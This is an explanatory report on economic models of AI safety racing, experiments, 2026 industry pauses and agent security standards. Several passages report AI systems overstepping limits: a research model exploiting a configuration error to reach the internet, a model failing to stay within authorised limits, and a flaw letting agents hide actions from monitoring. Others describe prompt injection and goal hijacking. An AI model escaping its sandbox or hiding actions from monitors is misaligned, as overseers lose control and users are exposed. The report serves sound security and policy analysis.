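
The two vendors sell finished products, but many agents come from a chain of companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer, who builds a general-purpose AI, and a specialist, who adapts it for a particular use. The developer and the specialist agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. The developer then chooses a level of safety, which the specialist can raise.

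A weak rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. To see why using the paper's formulas, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies share equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

1. Without regulation, the developer adds 1 unit and the specialist adds 1 more. The final safety level is 2, and each company earns 3.
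2. A regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6. The developer now knows that the specialist will have to reach 1.6 whatever happens, so it adds nothing.
3. The specialist does all the work and stops at 1.6. The developer's profit rises to 3.2, and the specialist's falls to 0.64.

Any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has this effect here. Below 1.5, the developer earns more by investing as before.

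Requirements on both companies avoid the problem and can leave both better off. If the developer must reach a safety level of 1.2 and the specialist 2.5, the developer earns 3.56 and the specialist 3.31. Without regulation, each company invests too little because it pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but receives only half the revenue, whereas the requirements commit both to doing more. For agents, a standard that covered only the harness would be a comparable mistake, because it would let the model developer neglect resistance to prompt injection.

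But revenue in this model rises with safety, which assumes that buyers can see how safe a product is and will pay more for a safer one. The model therefore leaves out the lemons problem, in which buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones. It also treats the two companies' work as interchangeable, although a sandbox and a well-trained AI model stop different attacks.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition between the companies that build on the AI. One provider sells access to a model to several firms, which use it in competing products. The example is travel agencies whose customer service chatbots may give bad advice about cancellations. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then decide how much safety training to add and, finally, how much to sell. Accidents cost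 the firms money through lost reputation or penalties.

A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where k is the safety data the firm collects and n is the provider's safety data. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data is less suited to the firm's task. Under this formula, each extra batch of data prevents fewer accidents than the last. It has the same form as an equation in Gordon and Loeb's 2002 work on how much a company should spend to prevent security breaches.

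Competition makes the firms invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. The firm profits from those sales, but for the industry they are mostly a transfer. Under Tsoy's formulas, a firm's gain from lowering its costs is about 1.3 times the industry's gain when two firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and about 2.3 times when five do.

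However, more competition doesn't necessarily mean more safety. Moving from two such firms to five lowers each firm's reward for cutting costs by about a third, because each firm sells less and gains less per sale from preventing an accident. The firms still invest more than the target level, but that level falls as firms are added. With many firms, total investment can rise again because the provider can sell its safety work to more customers.

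The provider may invest too little in safety training, because the training benefits every firm but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through fees. With a subscription fee and equal bargaining power, it recovers half. Tsoy finds that the firms would sometimes gain by jointly paying for more training, but they don't because each negotiates alone. An industry body could help in those cases, since all its members would benefit.

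Weak regulation doesn't backfire in this model. A minimum safety level for the firms or the provider either has no effect or raises investment, though a very strict one may lead firms to give up the AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the different result in Laufer and colleagues to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events seems to matter most. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fee, so it can charge for part of what its work saves a firm in compliance costs. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer has already agreed to a fixed share of revenue and gets nothing for lowering the specialist's costs. Which model fits agents better depends on the contracts. A product maker that pays a standard price per token and can easily switch AI models is probably closer to Tsoy's case.

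In this model, moving liability from the firms to the provider raises the provider's fees and changes nothing else, including how much everyone invests. Adding new liability usually raises investment, unless most of the cost comes from accidents that training could not prevent. In that case, it mainly makes the business less profitable.

The encouraging result about competition depends on accidents costing the firms money, as in the first two rows of the two-vendor table. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI access doesn't allow one firm to drive out the others, so the model mostly leaves out the reward for being first. The accidents in the model are also ordinary errors, which become rarer with more training data. Prompt injection is different because an attacker who fails can keep looking for whatever the training missed.

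### Models of frontier development

A second group of models covers the race to build more capable AI, where the danger is a disaster rather than a flawed product. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential one, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on it and restates its main assumptions. Several teams compete, and each can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety. The winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster happens, and a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of zero. A number called enmity, from 0 to 1, measures how bad it is for a team when a rival wins, with 1 meaning as bad as a disaster.

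If two equally capable teams know they are equal and both have a safety level of 80%, then with enmity at 1, each wins half the time and avoids disaster in 80% of those wins, for an expected payoff of 0.4. A team that cuts its safety to 79% wins for certain and expects 0.79. The other team then has the same reason to cut to 78%, and the cuts continue until almost no safety is left. With enmity at 0, a team expects 0.8 whoever wins, so cutting its safety to 79% would only lower its payoff to 0.79.

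The result depends on the winner taking everything and on each team choosing its level of safety once, with no chance to respond to the other. Neither assumption holds in the market for coding agents, where several companies sell competing products and update them every week.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate, β, with its rival's.

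The firms can race at full speed forever or pace themselves. If they pace themselves, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety waits until its rival has caught up, and then both advance no faster than safety does. The effective hazard determines whether either strategy is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by abandoning it. This hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing just as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

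| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ | Is racing stable? | Is pacing stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The term 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets by racing instead of keeping pace with safety. When both firms race, that speed raises profits at rate α − β, and they prefer both racing to both keeping pace with safety if the hazard is lower than this extra growth. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm gives up growth at the full rate α by slowing down, so it takes a higher hazard to make it slow down.

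Between the limits, both firms would rather pace but may still be stuck in a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm that starts slightly ahead ends up with about 1.5% less if it slows down while its rival keeps racing than if it had raced too. This problem is milder than the two vendors', because a firm in this model is willing to pace if it expects its rival to do the same, while a vendor gains by not adopting the safeguard even if it expects its rival to adopt it.

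Greater danger makes restraint easier in this model, because the disaster would destroy the firms' own profits. Most security incidents don't do that. OpenAI, for example, still sells its models after the Hugging Face break-in. A vendor that expects to survive a breach is effectively in the top row, where only racing is stable. Fudenberg and Koh leave harm to others out of the model, but they point out that firms that cared about it would find pacing easier.

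### Why detection speed matters

Restraint also depends on how quickly each vendor can see what the other is doing. Suppose the two vendors agree to adopt the safeguard and decide each year whether to keep it. A vendor that secretly drops it earns 3 more each year until the rival notices, and then the agreement collapses and both lose their 2 a year for good. If the rival notices after one year, the agreement holds as long as each vendor values next year's money at 60% or more of this year's. That minimum rises to about 77% if the rival takes two years to notice, and to about 90% if it takes five.

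Fudenberg and Koh find something similar when a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it releases them. In the middle range of hazard, pacing is stable only if the delay before release is short enough, because a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out. With the parameters in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the delay can be about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6 under their formula. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Shortening it would not help if the hazard were below the lower limit, because firms would then race even if nothing were hidden.

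However, more transparency isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops can't restart, and the danger comes from developing new technology, not from having it. If both firms are known to be rational and see each other's decisions immediately, the race ends by a definite point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time.

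They then suppose that each firm suspects the other is a type that will never stop. When trust is low, both race until the disaster happens, but when it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At levels of trust in between, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. An early stop becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. An audit scheme that reports once a year could therefore do little good, or even some harm, where monthly reports would work.

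### Prizes and shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of sharing a danger. In its model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster research gets a lab to AI that surpasses human scientists sooner, and getting there before its rivals improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

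Under a common rule, the labs choose one research share that maximises their joint payoff. Racing labs go faster because each counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and because each hopes to take the prize from the others. Gan removes these two forces one at a time.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
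|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Labs race, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

The period of fast progress lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under the common rule. The prize contest accounts for 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between the two cases if it is removed first, but only 39% if the hazard externality is removed first. Because the two forces multiply each other, neither figure is the contest's true share, and Gan averages them to get 65%.

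These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, not on measurements of the AI industry. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The contest therefore accounts for any speed that the other forces don't. In reality, labs might also race because they think the danger is small or trust themselves more than their rivals. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

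In this model, more competitors make the race more dangerous. The risk rises from 53% with two labs, which devote 11% of their computing power to research, to 81% with four or five, which devote 95%, the most the model allows. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, but the risk falls only to 57%.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slower would fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh find that such restraint can sometimes last. They disagree mainly because each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it, so it can't punish a rival that breaks its word, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond by racing. If labs can detect a broken pledge and react quickly, Gan's conclusion is probably too pessimistic.

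### What the models imply for the White House Accord

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the accord wouldn't slow the race even if it were legally binding, because it lets each company choose how fast to develop AI.

The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs work harder on safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Labs would offset part of the benefit by speeding up, raising the share devoted to research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4%. Gan finds a similar response when safety research becomes more productive: labs offset between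 26% and 34% of the gain by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep pace with safety then give up less growth.

Gan's verdict is little help in judging whether the accord would make agent products more secure, because the labs in the model don't choose their own spending on safety and the model doesn't measure how well an audit works. A company that buys a coding agent is better off if audits lead the vendor to fix its sandbox, even if the next model arrives just as soon. The two-vendor example is a better guide to the effect of audits. Audits could lead vendors to spend more on safeguards if buyers see the results or if failing an audit carries a penalty, but the accord sets no penalties and doesn't require the companies to publish what the auditors find.

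## What do companies and experimental subjects do under competition?

Models of AI races assume that competitors will cut safety when doing so benefits them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave by paying them to play a simple race. Their data only weakly support the claim in the paper's title. Companies' behaviour is even harder to interpret. Studies of ordinary software have reached different conclusions about whether vendors fix flaws faster when they have more rivals, and in 2026 AI companies both loosened and tightened their safety practices.

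### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each ran an imaginary company racing one other for "technological supremacy".

1. In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5.
2. The round also pays a few points. A Safe player earns 1 point if the rival is Safe too and 0.6 if the rival is Unsafe. An Unsafe player earns 2.4 or 2.
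3. Both players then see each other's choice, position and accumulated risk.
4. After the fifth round and every later one, the race ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
5. The player who is ahead wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 each.
6. A winner or tied player may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who loses the race faces no setback.

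The prize is so much larger than the points from each round that a single Unsafe choice can be worth a lot. The table compares what a player can expect from a nine-round race under these rules with what people did.

| Cap on risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe choice against a rival who is always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 109 points | 61 points | 64.0% |
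| 60% | 59 points | 103 points | 27 points | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 points | 99 points | 7 points | 56.4% |

With the two higher caps, both players do far better if both stay Safe, but each is tempted to get ahead by choosing Unsafe once. The two vendors who couldn't show buyers their safeguard were in a similar position.

The experiment was completed by 340 people. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 players, from the second round onward. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected that people would choose Unsafe less often with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, and that a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would predict Unsafe choices.

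The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that players weren't behaving as the original model had predicted. People in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant.

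### How much falling behind mattered

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han designed after their predictions failed. In the version of the analysis that best supports it, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% when both players had just chosen Safe (a coefficient of −0.296 on being ahead, p = 0.048). A player who would choose Unsafe 58% of the time when level would choose it about 65% of the time when one step behind.

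This effect is fragile. It loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round move. It also depends on the player's last move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the same coefficients imply that those who were *ahead* were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. If the analysis doesn't let the effect vary with the last move, position has no clear effect.

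There is stronger evidence that players respond to each other. If a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had chosen Safe. This result was statistically significant in every version of the exploratory analysis that included it, but fell just short of significance in the preregistered analysis (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating any of these associations as causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

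The experiment can't show whether competition makes people less careful, because every player had exactly one rival and the same prize. It would have needed a comparison group that played alone or for a smaller prize. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but their design doesn't support this.

### Language models in the players' place

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with seven language models as players. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so this isn't an independent check of the original study. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

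Similar averages can come from very different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the cap was low and almost never when it was high, while people's choices varied widely at every cap level. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which comes closer to varying the amount of competition. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as rivals were added, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures don't isolate the effect of more rivals.

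In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33.1% of the time) than when it was first (19.7%), as the original title would suggest. When the researchers described its executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50.2% of the time when last and 63.2% when first. The likely reason, according to Pham and colleagues, is that a player who often chooses Unsafe moves faster and so tends to be in front. This also makes it hard to measure how position affects people's choices.

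It's also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The main comprehension test used a smaller model outside the seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time.

Neither study provides much evidence about firms. In the experiments, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an insecure agent can harm customers and strangers. The players also see each other's choices immediately, while a company may not learn for months that a rival has skipped a safeguard. Unlike a company, a person playing for £2 has no security team or lawyers, and no reputation to protect.

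### Do vendors with more rivals fix flaws faster?

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) studied companies that sell ordinary software. One flaw often affects several vendors' products, so the study compared how long vendors took to release a patch (a fix) when different numbers of other vendors shared the flaw. Vendors patched faster when more others shared it, whether those others were direct rivals or sold something else.

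*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the study, estimated two separate effects. Competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, because users could compare how quickly similar products responded and penalise the slow ones. The threat of disclosure brought it forward by about 24 days, because attackers can learn about a flaw from one vendor's patch, which exposes any vendor that hasn't fixed the same flaw.

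By contrast, *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) found that web browser vendors released patches about five days earlier when they had one fewer competitor, although a vendor that dominated the market was slower. The study covered 586 flaws that vendors had patched between 2007 and 2016. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reached the same two conclusions with data from 2009 to 2018.

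Jo explains this with a model in which browsers are free and vendors compete for users only through security. If all users are willing to switch, each of *n* vendors invests in proportion to √(n − 1)/n. A monopolist invests nothing, because its users have nowhere to go. With two vendors, each invests 0.50 on this scale. The figure falls to 0.47 with three vendors and 0.40 with five, because each has a smaller share of users to win. The model therefore predicts that a second vendor greatly increases investment in security, while further vendors slightly reduce what each one invests.

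The two sets of findings conflict less directly than they seem to, because Arora and colleagues counted the vendors that shared a particular flaw, while Jo counted the browsers on the market. Users can easily compare vendors that have to fix the same flaw, but having more browsers to choose from doesn't tell them which is secure. Because 441 of the 586 flaws in the browser study were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, the five-day effect may partly reflect changes at Microsoft that had little to do with the number of rivals.

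In Jo's 2017 data, a policy of publishing flaws after a fixed period shortened patching time by around 50 days, about ten times the effect of one extra competitor. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors also patched faster under pressure from legislation.

All of these studies measure how quickly vendors repair a product they have already released. Competition could make a vendor patch quickly and also launch too early, which would fit Ross Anderson's argument about shipping early.

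### Pledges and pauses in 2026

The clearest sign of competition reducing a company's caution is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous capabilities. The previous version committed Anthropic to pausing development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Under the version introduced on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026). This evidence is unusual because the policy itself made caution depend on a rival's position. However, it shows only what Anthropic was prepared to promise, which may differ from what it would do.

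Within six months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work.

| When | Company | What it paused or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and the riskier environments used in reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training environments |
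| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until training resumed on 1 October |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |

The August pauses, which followed the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's discovery of its own incidents, don't seem to have delayed OpenAI's next product for long. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

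The September pause was broader but also short. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September and resumed training six days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access during the pause and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before it resumed training.

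So the pause produced some real security work, but outsiders have had little chance to judge whether it was enough. OpenAI didn't announce until 23 October that it had resumed training. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had described several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

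The three-week gap also matters for cooperation, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model restraint lasts only if each company can see soon enough that its rival has sped up again. A rival that was holding back because OpenAI had stopped would have relied on outdated information for three weeks.

### Amodei's call for a common pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for coordination in an essay on 12 September, proposing that AI companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry agree on a pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

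On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, citing Meta's own decision to hold back Muse (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). On this view, companies don't need an agreement if they already delay products that aren't ready. But a delay shows only that a company found something to fix, and Meta employees were still reporting problems with Muse in November.

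That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. The biggest sacrifice may be a six-week delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage about the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

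Roger Dearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety, which he considers another real sacrifice.

The delay is some evidence against the simplest race models, in which a company never slows down unless its rivals do too. In February Anthropic had stopped promising to pause when it lacked a significant lead, and in November it delayed anyway while describing the race as close. But outsiders can't easily estimate how much Anthropic gave up by waiting. It could go on selling and improving its existing products in the meantime, and a theft of its weights would have directly helped its competitors. Better protection for the weights also does little for a customer whose coding agent reads a planted instruction.

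Amodei evidently doesn't expect voluntary steps to be enough, since he wants legislation too. His proposals include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without arguing that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

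### Evidence from the products themselves

Most of these decisions concerned training, not the security of agents on sale. The best direct example of a product held back is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model in October, after internal tests in which it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). For an agent, that is a security failure of the kind that leads to control incidents, and in this case OpenAI found it before customers did.

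OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up only an improvement to its flagship. A company with no comparable product to sell might have decided differently. Falling behind could affect a decision like this, but one decision by one company can't establish that it does.

A company's security budgets from before and after a rival entered its market would be better evidence, but AI companies don't normally publish them for individual products. Claude Code's release notes show that Anthropic removed some interruptions soon after adding them. That might be a response to competition, but it might equally be a response to annoyed users, who would complain even if no other coding agent existed.

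Former employees might know how a company weighs a product's security against its launch date, but their public warnings can be about something else. For example, NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, warned that AI could kill all humans.

Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top" in which rivals adopt one another's good practices. There is a little evidence of companies copying each other, such as Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators, but making a promise is much easier than building a safeguard. If two products acquire similar sandboxes, one company may have copied the other, or both may have responded to the same attacks.

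### Why did the companies hold back?

Fear of liability and of losing customers could explain the August and September pauses, even if concern for the wider public played no part. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits and needed to secure its own systems. A monopolist in the same position would probably have paused too.

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in August. One may have been responding to the other, since people in the experiment tended to match a careful rival, and pausing puts a company at less of a disadvantage when a competitor has also stopped. But each company had its own incidents to deal with, so it might have paused whatever the other did.

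If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic's November delay is harder to attribute to fear after an incident. But a company that sells itself as careful may gain customers, recruits and goodwill from lawmakers by showing restraint, and if so, competition would encourage caution. The February policy change suggests that competition had the opposite effect at the same company. Both effects could be real, since a company can compete on its reputation for safety and still fear losing its place.

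Researchers could test this more directly for agents by using Arora and colleagues' method. Many agents share components such as container software and MCP servers, so a single flaw can affect several competing products. Researchers could compare how quickly each company fixes a shared flaw, and whether companies act faster when more of their rivals are affected. This would at least separate the effect of competition from the seriousness of the flaw. Companies would first have to publish when they learned of each flaw and which version fixed it.

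## Who is writing security standards for agents, and what do they ask for?

More than ten organisations have published standards or guidance on agent security since late 2025, and none of them is in charge. Most of it is voluntary advice. The few pass-or-fail requirements mainly cover how agents connect to other systems, how they identify themselves, and how quickly a company must report an incident.

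### Connecting agents to tools and to each other

MCP connects an agent to its tools. A second open protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to each other, so that a company's travel-booking agent could pass a booking to an airline's agent. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, two months later. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all back the fund, although they sell competing agents. MCP's maintainers still decide what goes into the specification.

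MCP's most concrete security rules concern access tokens, the temporary keys an agent presents to a tool. Each token identifies the service it is meant for. Since June 2025, a tool server that uses MCP's authorisation method has had to reject tokens issued for a different service. Otherwise a token meant for a calendar might also open a payment system. A tester can check this by sending the wrong token and seeing whether the server rejects it. The server also may not forward the agent's token to anyone else. But authorisation was still optional in the November 2025 revision, so a server with no authorisation could also comply with MCP.

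In A2A, each agent has an "agent card", a machine-readable description of its skills and the authentication it requires from callers. The protocol leaves issuing the credentials to other systems.

These rules establish who is calling but don't check whether the text that arrives is safe. A mail server can pass every check and still deliver an email with a planted instruction. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the security of MCP's access controls depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone", and cites a May 2026 paper on MCP by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

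### Giving each agent an identity

When an agent logs in with its user's password, the company's records attribute the agent's actions to the user. If a database is deleted, nobody can tell from those records whether the user or the agent did it.

NIST began a project on AI agent identity and authorization with a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It asked industry, among other questions, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, as Biometric Update reports in *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The project excludes language models that don't act through tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* (2026).

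NIST received about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its identity programme. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his centre starts such work. More respondents wanted to adapt existing identity standards than to replace them.

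A NIST post of 27 August describes what adapting them could involve. A Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, names several existing or emerging standards. The table applies six of these standards to the shop whose coding agent leaked a database key.

| Standard | What it does | Effect in the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives a running program its own verifiable identity | The records name the agent, not the developer |
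| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password | The agent can reach the code but not the customer database |
| DPoP | Ties a token to a secret key held by the program that received it | A thief who copies only the token can't use it |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describe a permission in detail | The permission covers one folder instead of the whole project |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the original authorisation along a chain of services | A later service can see which task the request belongs to |
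| AuthZEN | Gives programs a common way to ask a separate policy system for a decision | Code outside the model decides whether the agent may open a file |

NIST says that companies can already issue short-lived tokens restricted to one service and a narrow purpose. It also warns that adopting a modern protocol doesn't automatically narrow access. A company can adopt OAuth and still give its agent the same broad role as an administrator.

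*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written by three NIST staff members and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE, set out ten tenets in October (summarised in Biometric Update, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, 2026). Each agent should have its own identity, which a company can trace to whoever launched the agent. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should step in when the stakes rise. A system separate from the model should determine what the agent is permitted to do. The agent's actions should be recorded in a log it can't alter.

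NIST's tenets depend on each other. For example, an agent with its own identity is easy to trace, but it is still dangerous if it has an administrator's permissions. To stop an outsider from turning an agent into a confused deputy, NIST combines clear delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the model, and access decisions made by deterministic controls. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which makes the tenets stricter about probabilistic controls than most industry advice.

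NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers, followed by a practice guide with working examples. The guide should be much easier to test against than the tenets, because engineers could reasonably disagree about what "minimal" access means for a general-purpose coding agent.

Other groups have reached similar conclusions about identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), an industry paper from April, proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity, because systems built for long-lived human accounts work poorly when one agent acts for many users at once. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST that people expect more detailed control over agents than current identity systems can provide.

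The Kantara Initiative, another identity group, tried to extend its existing risk framework to agents but had to write a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. One risk it names is "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its permissions stay the same. This would apply to a coding agent that gets new features every week under a permission its user granted months ago. Kantara's finding is compatible with NIST's approach, since a company can assess new risks and still use OAuth to limit them.

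### Designing a secure agent

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security flaws, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 9 December 2025. The list begins with goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects the agent, often through prompt injection. It also covers misused tools, abused privileges, compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread from one agent to others, misplaced human trust, and rogue agents.

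OWASP advises developers to treat all text from documents and other outside sources as untrusted, limit the agent's tools, and require human approval for high-impact actions. A list like this helps a development team notice what it has forgotten, but it is less useful for comparing products, because a vendor can address all ten risks and still do it badly.

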